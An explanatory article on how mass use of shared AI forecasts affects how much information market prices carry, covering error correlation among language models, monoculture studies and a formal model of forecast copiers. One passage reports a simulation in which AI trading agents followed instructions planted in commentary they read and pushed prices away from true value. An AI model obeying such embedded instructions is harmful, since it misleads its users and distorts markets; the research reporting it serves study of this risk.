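# How mass adoption of AI forecasts could erode the information content of markets

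## How a market price gathers information, and who now trades on AI forecasts

A market price is the amount at which people are currently willing to buy and sell something. It also roughly summarizes what those people believe, because they tend to buy when they think a thing is worth more than its price and sell when they think it is worth less. Outsiders can use this information. A lender may check a company's share price before setting the terms of a loan, and someone can estimate how likely an election result is from the price of a bet on it.

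Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from large amounts of text and will now forecast a share price or an election for anyone who asks. Many people ask the same few models. If they trade on the answers, it becomes less clear what an outsider can learn from the price.

In the classic account, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could hold all the facts on which an economy runs, because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits in separate heads. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine standing idle or a ship sailing half empty. Hayek thought such knowledge could not enter statistics, because statisticians produce totals by lumping unlike things together. In his example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in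 the world, or a source of supply disappears. The few people who know about it change what they buy, the price rises, and users everywhere start to economise on tin. Most of them never find out, or need to know, which of the two happened.

Shares work in much the same way, though here people want to know how much a company will earn. Suppose a garden-tool maker's shares look worth $100 each, based on its published accounts. Ruth, an investor, has visited a supplier and seen unexpectedly large orders, which make a share worth $6 more. Omar has heard from shop managers that customers keep returning the new lawnmower, which makes a share worth $2 less. Tess lives near a rival's factory and has noticed it winding down, which adds $4. Together, these facts put the value at $108, but nobody knows all of them.

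Ruth buys until the price reaches $106, where she sees no more profit. Omar on his own would have put the value at $98, but he takes the $6 rise as a sign that somebody has good news. He combines this with his own bad news, arrives at $104, and sells until the price falls that far. Tess combines the $104 price with her own news in the same way and buys until the price reaches $108. The price is now right, although no investor learned what the other two had seen.

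Each of them held a private signal, which is information about an asset's value that one trader has and the public record does not contain. Their trading moved that information into the price, a process called price discovery. The signals were also independent, meaning that an error in one is unrelated to errors in the others. Ruth may overestimate the importance of the orders and Omar that of the lawnmowers, but nothing makes all the traders err in the same direction, so in a large market their errors tend to cancel.

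Now suppose Paul, who knows nothing about the company, sells a large holding on a hunch just after Ruth has bought. His selling takes the price from $106 to $103, and Omar cannot tell whether the fall reflects news. If he takes $103 at face value, he arrives at $101, and Tess then stops buying at $105, three dollars short. Economists call people who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value noise traders. They make prices harder to read, but markets seem to need them, since few people want to trade if everyone on the other side knows more than they do. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) points out that in the standard models, informed traders use the noise as camouflage, and without it the market can fail altogether.

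Price informativeness is how much an observer's uncertainty about an asset's value falls when the observer sees its price. One common way of putting a number on it uses the variance, the average squared error of the observer's best guess. With V for the value and p for the price:

informativeness = 1 − Var(V | p) / Var(V)

If an observer's guesses typically miss by $10 without the price and by $6 with it, this gives 1 − 36/100, or 0.64. A result of 0 would mean the price is no help, and 1 would mean the observer can work out the value exactly from the price.

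Nobody can ever look up V for a share, but prediction markets avoid this problem. Their contracts pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance will pay 63 cents for the contract, expecting to gain 7 cents, and someone who thinks the chance is 55% will sell at that price. Their trades settle around a price that people read as a probability, and once the outcome is known, anyone can compare the two.

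Researchers can also use these contracts to test the weakest point in the garden-tool story, Omar's ability to work out what a price move means. Galanis gave AI traders one clue each (two in the hardest version) and let them trade a contract whose outcome could be worked out by combining all the clues. When traders had to reason about only one other trader's clue, the median market price implied a probability of almost 1 for the right answer. In the hardest puzzle, which requires several layers of reasoning about what others know, the implied probability was 0.5, so an outsider would have learned nothing from the price.

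### New facts and better readings of old ones

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier, much as Ruth did, with one who uses a powerful AI model to find a subtle pattern in reports that anyone can download. Both may profit, and they may move the price by the same amount, but only the visit adds a fact that was missing from the published record. The AI user adds a better interpretation of that record, and a thousand people running the same model on the same reports would all add the same interpretation. Hayek's knowledge of time and place is mostly the kind that Ruth found on her visit, and a model that works from published text can use it only after somebody has published it.

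Better analysis of public data still adds to what people can learn from a price, and how much it adds depends on who is looking. Shimao divides what an observer can learn from a price into information that would be new even to someone with the best available analysis of public data, and analysis that stronger traders have already done and weaker ones can infer from it. In a numerical model of a market, the spread of strong AI cut the first kind by about 13% but raised the amount that a less capable observer could learn from the price by about 36%.

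The cut happens because a trader whose AI has already inferred likely sales from the reports changes her estimate less when she hears from the supplier, so she trades less on what she heard, and less of it reaches the price. The percentages come from a model market, and real ones could differ a good deal. Shimao also has some evidence on a narrower point from 58,807 company-quarters of US data. Adding the share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return reduced the squared error of a simple earnings forecast by 0.60%, and that of a richer forecast by 0.14%. Both gains are small, but the simple forecast, which made less use of the public record, gained about four times as much from the price data.

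The CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026), a report from the professional body for investment analysts, goes further, proposing that prices increasingly reflect whichever machine interpretation of the news is dominant. Testing this hypothesis about where markets are heading would require some idea of how much information prices reflected before this shift.

### What prices take in without AI

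In a real stock market, nobody can directly measure how much of traders' information has reached the price, because nobody knows what each trader knows. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, avoided this problem by using laboratory markets, where the experimenters hand out the information and so know who holds what. Using 664 such markets from five studies, they estimated that prices reflected almost all of the public information and less than half of the private information. The results fit semi-strong efficiency, in which prices reflect all public information, but are far from strong-form efficiency, in which prices reflect all private information as well.

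An LLM works mainly from public information, which prices in the laboratory experiments already reflected almost fully. Those prices fell short on private information, where a model shared by many traders has the least to offer. But the experiments may understate how much better reading can add. Public information in an experiment tends to be a short, clear hint, while a real company's public record runs to thousands of pages, and real prices may well miss details in footnotes.

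Some laboratory markets do much worse. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports prices that had zero correlation with the asset's underlying value. Those prices were not especially volatile, so a steady price does not prove that any trader is informed. *Overweighting of public information in financial markets* (Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2020) is more relevant to AI forecasts, because a popular forecast is much like a signal that every trader can see. When the experimenters released such a signal, traders sought less information of their own and prices became less informative, mainly because the public signal had too much influence on prices.

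### Who trades on AI forecasts in late 2026

Most large investment firms now use AI in some way. Knab's *EFAMA survey* (2026) reports that 64% of 125 European asset managers run live AI systems and 91% plan to spend more, although only 21.5% measure the return on that spending. Some of these systems may only do work such as summarising contracts, so at most 64% of the managers trade on AI forecasts. Among hedge funds, Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that all three firms are extending AI across investment research while cautioning against depending on it. Hedge funds have a financial reason to keep using AI. Galanis cites 2026 work by Sheng and co-authors, which found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns (returns beyond what their risks would explain) 2–4% a year higher than funds that did not.

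Estimates of how many private investors use AI vary widely depending on who runs the survey and how. YouGov, a polling firm, found that 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser say they use AI tools. SoFi, which sells investment accounts, put the share of investors who use AI for decisions at 75% in its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026). Finimize (2026) found that 40% use AI for research every week, but its 2,808 respondents came from its own community of people interested enough to join an investment research service.

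Much of the gap comes from how surveys define AI use. In a spring survey by Investing.com, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026), 24% of investors used AI tools regularly, 27% used them occasionally, and 11% had tried them once or twice. That adds up to 62%, but only 22% used AI to help with portfolio decisions. The asset manager Fidelity International surveyed 13,000 private investors in Europe and Asia Pacific, and International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* puts the British share at 23%, with 36% among those aged 18 to 34 and 5% among the over-55s. For the share of all investors who use AI in their investment decisions, between a seventh and a quarter seems a safer guess than three quarters.

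Some investors also let AI trade for them. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to a separate account that the customer funds. At launch the agents could trade only shares. By 29 September, according to Robinhood (2026), more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. That is close to 200 uses per account each day, but these include looking up market data, so the number of orders must be much lower.

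Robinhood also announced agents built into its own app. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they are available to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. One OpenAI model is free until the end of the year, which will probably lead many customers to choose the same model. By default, the customer still approves each trade.

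The same app will sell signals for the agents to use. Outside companies offer weather forecasts for traders at $5 a month, a detector of stocks that are spreading on social media at $8, and, soon, satellite images of real-world activity at $10. A satellite picture of a crowded car park provides new information, as Ruth's supplier visit did. But once thousands of agents subscribe, that information is no longer private, and if one agent misreads the picture, many others are likely to misread it the same way.

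All these surveys count people rather than the money they trade, which is what moves prices. None measures the share of trading that follows AI forecasts, or how often two investors received the same forecast. The answers also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant got closer to actual behaviour by pairing a survey of over 2,000 private investors with more than 40,000 questions that investors had put to a brokerage's AI chatbot, but a question doesn't show that the investor went on to trade. It is hardest to find out what the people who now follow AI would otherwise have done.

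For the garden-tool maker, the effect depends on which trader adopts the AI forecast. If Paul gives up his hunches and follows a forecast based on a good reading of the accounts, his $3 push on the price disappears and the price becomes easier to interpret. If instead Omar follows the forecast and stops talking to shop managers, the news about the lawnmowers never reaches the market, and the price stops at $110 when the share is worth $108.

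The forecast may also be wrong. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rank stocks by their likely return over the following week. It favoured stocks that had recently done well, although recent returns in the same data tended to reverse. When many traders use the same forecast, a shared AI signal, they also share its error, so their mistakes do not cancel as Ruth's and Omar's would. Copying AI forecasts can therefore raise or lower price informativeness, depending on whom the copiers replace and whether the forecast is right.

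## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts makes them more accurate only if their errors differ. If a share is worth $100, valuations of $110 and $90 average to $100, but a thousand valuations of $110 still average to $110.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, explain how well groups of AI models forecast with an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994. Take N forecasts p₁ to p_N with average p̄, and an outcome y that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

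(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

When a group's forecast is the average of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around the group's forecast. Suppose three forecasters give an event chances of 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their squared errors average 0.117 and the spread is 0.027, so the group's squared error is 0.09. A group of three people who all said 70% would have the same squared error with no spread. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, repeats a warning from critics that this equation can't show that more disagreement makes a group more accurate. The benefit of averaging depends on whether the members' errors tend to go together over many forecasts.

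Error correlation measures this. It is 0 if two forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always miss on the same questions, in the same direction and in proportion. Suppose each of N forecasters is right on average, with error variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is r. The variance of their average is the sum over all N² pairings of errors, divided by N². Pairing each forecaster with himself contributes N terms of σ², and pairing different forecasters contributes N(N−1) terms of rσ². Together they give

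variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (N−1)r) / N

Independent forecasters would get σ²/N, so the group is only as good as this many independent ones:

effective number of forecasters = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.2, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 4.8 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, they are equivalent to about 1.3. Adding more forecasters soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.2, that limit is 5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the correlation between people in a crowd at 0.1 to 0.3. At those values, even a very large crowd is equivalent to only about three to ten independent people.

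### Copying one good forecaster

Suppose 100 people estimate what a share is worth. Each typically misses by $2, which is an error variance of 4, and the correlation between any two people is 0.2. An AI typically misses by $1, an error variance of 1, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. If nobody copies the AI, the variance of the crowd's average is 4/4.8, or 0.83. If 50 people drop their own estimates and repeat the AI's, the average is half AI forecast and half the mean of the other 50 people, which has a variance of 0.864:

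(½)² × 1 + (½)² × 0.864 = 0.47

If everyone copies the AI forecast, the crowd's average is that forecast, with a variance of 1.00. The average is then worse than it was without the AI, although it is much better when only some people copy.

| People who copy the AI | Variance if the AI's errors are unrelated to the crowd's | Variance if they have a correlation of 0.4 with the crowd's average error |
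|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 75 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If different models' errors are unrelated, the crowd's forecast is most accurate when about 45 people copy an AI. With 91 or more copiers, it is less accurate than it would be without AI. But each person who copies cuts their own error variance from 4 to 1, so individuals still have a reason to copy after 45 others have done so.

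The right-hand column is probably more realistic. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten AI models with prediction-market prices and reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's. These correlations are only a loose guide because they ignore the direction of the errors. If the true correlation is near 0.4, the gain from having half the crowd copy is about half as large.

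The result also depends on how accurate the AI is. If its error variance were 0.5, the average forecast would have an error variance of 0.50 with everyone copying the AI, compared with 0.83 with no one copying and 0.34 with half copying. So a shared forecast that is more accurate than the whole crowd can improve the average even when everyone uses it, but the average still gets worse when the last independent people start copying.

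Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a similar result about hiring. Two firms choose from the same candidates. Each can rank them with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire gets the runner-up on the shared list. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would have an independent ranking, and when that recruiter preferred someone else, that person would on average be a better hire than the runner-up.

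Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms should use whatever the other does, even though the two would hire better people if both kept their recruiters. This happens when the algorithm is only somewhat better than the recruiters. A nearly perfect one would help everybody, just as a very accurate AI does in the share example.

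How bad this gets is still open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the danger there does not look severe. In both models, a firm that hires badly suffers for it, whereas in a market, a trader who copies an AI makes the price less useful to lenders and others who had no part in the choice.

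### Three models, 568 questions

Spiro tested how similar the errors of different AI models are, using 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Each question had at least 20 human forecasters and an outcome that became known between 2019 and 2025. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of each question and asked for a probability. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a 70% forecast for something that never happened is an error of +0.7.

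The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.77. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro estimates that the three models together are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. But 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models at this correlation, and the formula gives 1.2 for three.

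Some of the questions were years old, so the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro removed 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right, and the mean correlation on the other 414 was 0.78.

A bigger problem is that luck also makes errors correlate. If two people who have never met each give the same fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads, their errors will be identical, so the correlation between them is 1. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error, 0.084 against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If the crowd's forecasts were as good as anyone's could be, luck alone would produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' errors, and the correlation between their avoidable errors would be roughly 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.77, which is still high. But the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 comes from other research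 on different questions, so the gap between people and AI may be narrower than the two figures suggest.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy AI, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November with its first after the start of February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the AI answers (a correlation of 0.20), but it had also moved towards the truth, as crowds do when news arrives. After allowing for that, Spiro found that the crowd had closed only 2.3% of its distance to the AI forecast, with a margin of error from −2.7% to 7.3%.

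This is weak evidence that people ignore AI. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, and the site publishes a median, which would hardly change if a few users copied an AI. Nobody could have consulted GPT-4o in February 2023, because it came out in 2024.

In the share example, traders gain less from copying the AI if it makes human mistakes. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd tended to err in the same subject areas as the models. The correlation between the crowd's average error and the models' was 0.87 across five areas, and on technology both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 points. On questions from after the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but the fall may be noise, because five areas are very few to calculate a correlation from and only 60 questions came after the launch.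 Spiro thinks the models learned the shared errors from human writing. If so, an AI forecast may repeat a mistake that many traders had already made without it.

### Newer models on real forecasts

The models Spiro tested are old by late 2026, but newer models' errors don't seem much more independent. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested four Claude models and two Qwen models from Alibaba on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The correlation between the models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 on questions resolved after June 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. A plausible reason is that models remember different things, so their errors differ on old questions, but they tend to give similar, hedged answers when they have to forecast. Tests on old questions may therefore understate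 how similar the models' errors will be on the questions traders care about.

These models could not search for news. Aitchison and colleagues gave their models a research stage before collecting forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions from mid-2025. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still gave much the same probabilities. Grok 4 and a model the team had trained for forecasting differed more. When the researchers tested every allowed combination of five forecasts, the best one used the specially trained model twice and Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok once each.

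Removing Grok from the team lowered its score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because the other could make up for the loss. Grok was only third in accuracy by itself, so most of its value came from differing from the other models. These gains are small in absolute terms, though, and 113 questions from one tournament are too few to establish the order of the models.

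Douven got a similar result with 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 254 questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. A program learned how much weight to give each model, and the weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). On the 94 questions that came after every model's training, the learned weights gave a mean squared error of 0.241. A simple average of all 15 models gave 0.313, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Combining the models without search therefore added very little.

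AI forecasts are much more accurate when the models can search for information. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) compared AI agents with the market price on 54 questions linked to Polymarket. Six models roughly matched the market with search, and every model did worse than the market without it. People therefore have a much better reason to copy AI than they did when Spiro's models were new. But search also adds a source of shared mistakes, because different agents may find the same articles.

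### What makes the errors alike

Many traders will ask the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, as traders in a simulated prediction market where a formula set the prices. The error correlation between copies was 0.70. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders, according to the effective-number formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling.

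The market of ten copies picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. As the number of copies increased from 5 to 40, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

When Begin and colleagues compared four model families of similar size, the correlation between models' errors was 0.68 within a family and 0.40 across families. Ten forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.40 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Using models from different companies helps, but far less than it would if their errors were independent.

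Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and push it towards the kind that people prefer. This step follows training on huge amounts of text and then on examples of good answers. They measured the correlation before and after preference training in Tulu 3, a family of open models from the research institute AllenAI. It rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times as large. Their explanation is that preference training concentrates a model on its most likely answer, so copies that would once have answered differently now agree.

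In a separate pair of models from Princeton, which differed only in preference training, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64. The real increase is probably smaller, because the model was right only 54% of the time before preference training, barely better than guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated.

Begin and colleagues also tried several remedies:

- **More randomness.** Raising the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, called temperature, from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.
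- **Different roles.** Telling each copy to act as a sceptic, a subject expert and so on cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, at no cost in accuracy.
- **Different models.** Mixing Llama with Qwen brought it down to about 0.40.

None of these made ten agents worth much more than two independent ones without making them less accurate.

These numbers come from small models answering quiz questions, not making forecasts. The questions are from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and models trained on the same web pages will tend to repeat the same ones, which probably raises the correlations. Quiz answers don't depend on luck, though, so the coin-toss problem in Spiro's figures doesn't arise here. The finding that more copies of one model add almost nothing should also hold for real forecasts, since it follows from the arithmetic once the correlation is high.

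### Better models err more alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models answering about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 models answering about 12,000 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if random. The evidence also suggests that models become less independent as they improve.

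Comparing models with random choice makes their agreement look more unusual than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and human test-takers cluster on them too. The differences between models are more informative. Pairs from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more in their mistakes. After Kim and colleagues accounted for this, more accurate models still agreed more, including models from different companies.

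*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern in models that judge which of two answers is better. The correlation between leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a freely downloadable one. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, but it picked the better answer 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a more varied panel of 11 models.

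So using a variety of models can make forecasts less accurate if it means using weaker ones. Averaging three independent models that each have an error variance of 1 gives a variance of 0.33, which is better than a single model with a variance of 0.5. If the three models' errors have a correlation of 0.42, the variance of the average is 0.61, which is worse than the single model. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) predicts that how much traders' errors move together should explain errors in market prices better than the number of AI companies they use.

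The same tendency appears even when models would benefit from choosing differently. In the minority game, a simple model of a market, each player chooses one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.24 between the choices of the most capable models and almost none between those of weaker models. When all the players were top models, they lost 0.40 per round on average, compared with 0.26 when all were weaker models. The correlation between top models fell to 0.16 when they played only each other, so they were slightly better at avoiding each other when there were no other players to exploit. These are correlations of choices, not forecast errors, so they are hard to compare with Spiro's 0.77.

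### Shared mistakes about stocks

Several AI models rely too heavily on recent returns when they forecast share prices. Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o favours recent winners, also asked two other models to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from its past monthly returns. GPT-4o's forecasts had a correlation of 0.74 with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.67 with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three relied heavily on the latest returns. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) finds the same pattern in forecasts for single stocks. If a stock had returned ten percentage points more in the past month, the model's forecast for the next month was about four points higher.

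The forecasts were also too high. For 500 randomly chosen cases, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the actual returns averaged 1.12%. Changing the instructions only partly helped. The best version, which first had the model study research on this bias, reduced the model's reliance on recent returns by about 30%.

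A shared bias like this is worse than the formula for the effective number implies, because the formula assumes that forecasters are right on average. Suppose the AI in the share example also values shares $1 too high on average. If everybody copies it, the mean squared error rises from 1.00 to 2.00, and averaging over AI users doesn't reduce it. If half the crowd copies it, the error rises from 0.47 to 0.72.

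The most recent test, *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), recorded the daily calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, most of them in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock on the same day, they all advised buying about 96% of the time. The figure was still 95.6% after the market had fallen. A call counted as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for the average single model and the 64.9% that would be expected from a majority of three equally accurate independent models.

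The 0.96 probably overstates how alike the models are. Three advisers who always say "buy" will be right and wrong together, whatever their reasoning. Zhang's count also leaves out advice to hold. Claude made 1,109 calls, but all three models made a call on the same stock on the same day in only 189 cases. In many of the missing cases, one model may have advised buying and another holding. DeepSeek advised selling in 27.5% of all its calls and Claude in 1.8%, so the models did not behave identically. The sample is also small and comes from one researcher and mostly one industry. But it does show a strong common lean towards buying, which fits the optimism that Chen and colleagues measured.

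### When the shared reasoning is right, and when it is wrong

Models may trade alike because they are all right, which does no harm, or because they make the same errors. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied both possibilities in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They first gave seven models 64 trading situations that differed in price trend, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and true value. They estimated how strongly each model traded to close that gap and treated the rest of its trading as a residual. They then measured how closely the residuals of different models moved together.

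Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals, with capability measured by general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no detectable difference. The statistics overstate the strength of the evidence because the 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. Still, the direction of the capability result matches what Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models.

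If the residuals have variance σ² and average correlation r, the variance of their average over N traders is

(1 − r)σ²/N + rσ²

The left-hand term shrinks as traders join, but the right-hand term doesn't, so it sets a floor on the variance. The effective number of forecasters comes from this same formula. Ross and colleagues estimated the floor at 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Adding more models could at best roughly halve the variance, so an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to about two independent traders.

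They then simulated a market in one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The market began with only noise traders, whom AI agents gradually replaced. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose. With only AI agents in the market, the average distance between price and value ranged from 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously. But the design made it likely that AI agents would improve the price, because each received a noisy signal of the true value and replaced a trader who knew nothing. Every AI user was like Paul in the garden-tool maker example, who gave up his hunches, and none was like Omar, who had news of his own to lose.

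In another version, every agent read the same eight pieces of commentary in each round, each with a claim that the value signal was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure. The more AI agents there were, the further the price was from the asset's value. With only AI agents, the average price error was five to seven times that in the market of noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was harmless. When the value jumped to 120, the agents rated the asset as overpriced and sold it.

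Since the commentary told the agents what to do, this result mainly shows that they will follow bad advice. Human traders who believed the same commentary would have pushed the price the same way, so this kind of failure doesn't require similar models. Real markets would also contain people who doubted the story and could profit by buying. But the result does show that adding traders does not necessarily make a price more accurate, because each additional agent read the same commentary and moved the price further from the truth.

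## What a shared forecast does to the price

An average of forecasts only roughly approximates a price, because traders also decide how much to buy, learn from the price as they trade, and place some orders for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. *Shared Private Signal and Information Aggregation* (Wang, 2026) models a market with these features in which many traders hold the same AI forecast. It extends a 1980 model by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, in which traders can pay to become informed.

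### How much an observer can learn

Wang's market has one asset and a very large number of small traders in three groups. Independent traders each have an independent signal, copiers all have the same AI signal, and uninformed traders see only the price. The asset's supply also varies at random, which makes the price a noisier signal, as Paul's selling did.

Let A be how strongly the independent traders respond to their information as a group. If all their estimates rise by 1 and the price stays put, they want to buy A more units. Let B be the same figure for the copiers. Because there are so many independent traders, their errors cancel and their total demand follows the true value, while the copiers' demand follows the value plus the AI's error. The price therefore moves up and down with

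A × value + B × (value + AI error) − random supply

An observer who knows A and B can divide this by A + B, which leaves the value with some blur around it:

value + B/(A + B) × AI error − 1/(A + B) × random supply

If v is the variance of the AI's error and z the variance of random supply, the blur has a variance of (B²v + z)/(A + B)². Turning that fraction upside down gives the precision of the price, which is higher when there is less blur:

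precision = (A + B)² / (B²v + z)

Everyone who trades on information adds to the numerator of this fraction. Copiers also add to the denominator, where doubling B quadruples the term that comes from the AI's error.

The table below illustrates the formula with invented numbers, using v = 0.5 and z = 1. The last column converts precision into price informativeness on the 0-to-1 scale introduced earlier, using the formula precision/(1 + precision). This conversion assumes that the observer's uncertainty before seeing the price has a variance of 1.

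| Who trades on information | A | B | Precision | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many independent traders | 2 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| Copiers replace half of them | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| Copiers replace all of them | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Few independent traders, nobody else informed | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same, with copiers added | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 0.73 |

The market is the same in the second and last rows, but copying lowered precision in one case and raised it in the other. Nobody could tell from the price which had happened.

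Wang keeps the random supply fixed, so the model leaves out noise traders who switch to the AI forecast. If copiers are former noise traders, z falls as B rises. Going from (1, 0) to (1, 1) while z drops from 1 to 0.5 would raise precision from 1 to 4, the same as in the market full of independent traders.

With only copiers trading, A is zero and the formula becomes 1/(v + z/B²), which rises toward 1/v as B grows but never reaches it. In the example that limit is 2, so no number of copiers could match the precision of 4 that independent traders achieved. Matching it would require the AI's error variance to be below 0.25.

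The limit is higher when copiers use models whose errors are only partly correlated. In *Correlated Signals, Data-Vendor Market Structure, and Price Informativeness*, Lopez-Lira (2026) derives such a limit, which depends only on the shared part of the error. If each model's error variance is 0.5 and the correlation between models is 0.4, the shared part has a variance of 0.2 and the limit rises from 2 to 5. At Spiro's correlation of 0.77, the limit is 2.6.

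### Why each copier trades less as copying spreads

With A fixed at 1 in the example, the price's precision rises with B until it peaks at 3, when B is 2. This is the highest precision possible, because it is the sum of the price's precision with independent traders alone (1) and the AI forecast's precision (2), and the market has no other information. If B rises above 2, the price gives too much weight to the AI's error and precision falls.

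In general the peak comes at B = z/(Av), and Wang proves that the copiers' trading never reaches it. A copier knows the AI forecast and so knows roughly how much the other copiers are pushing the price. If the forecast is high but the price is only middling, the independent traders probably have bad news, because the copiers' buying should have pushed the price higher. With more copiers, their buying should have raised the price further, so the same middling price suggests worse news, and each copier buys less in response to the forecast.

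Working through Wang's demand equations, the copiers' total response is

B = n × (1/v − AB/z)

where n is the number of copiers, scaled by their appetite for risk. The term 1/v is the weight that a copier would give the forecast if no one else had it, and AB/z is the deduction for what the price implies about the independent traders. If B ever reached z/(Av), the bracket would be zero and nobody would trade on the forecast at all, so B must settle at a lower figure.

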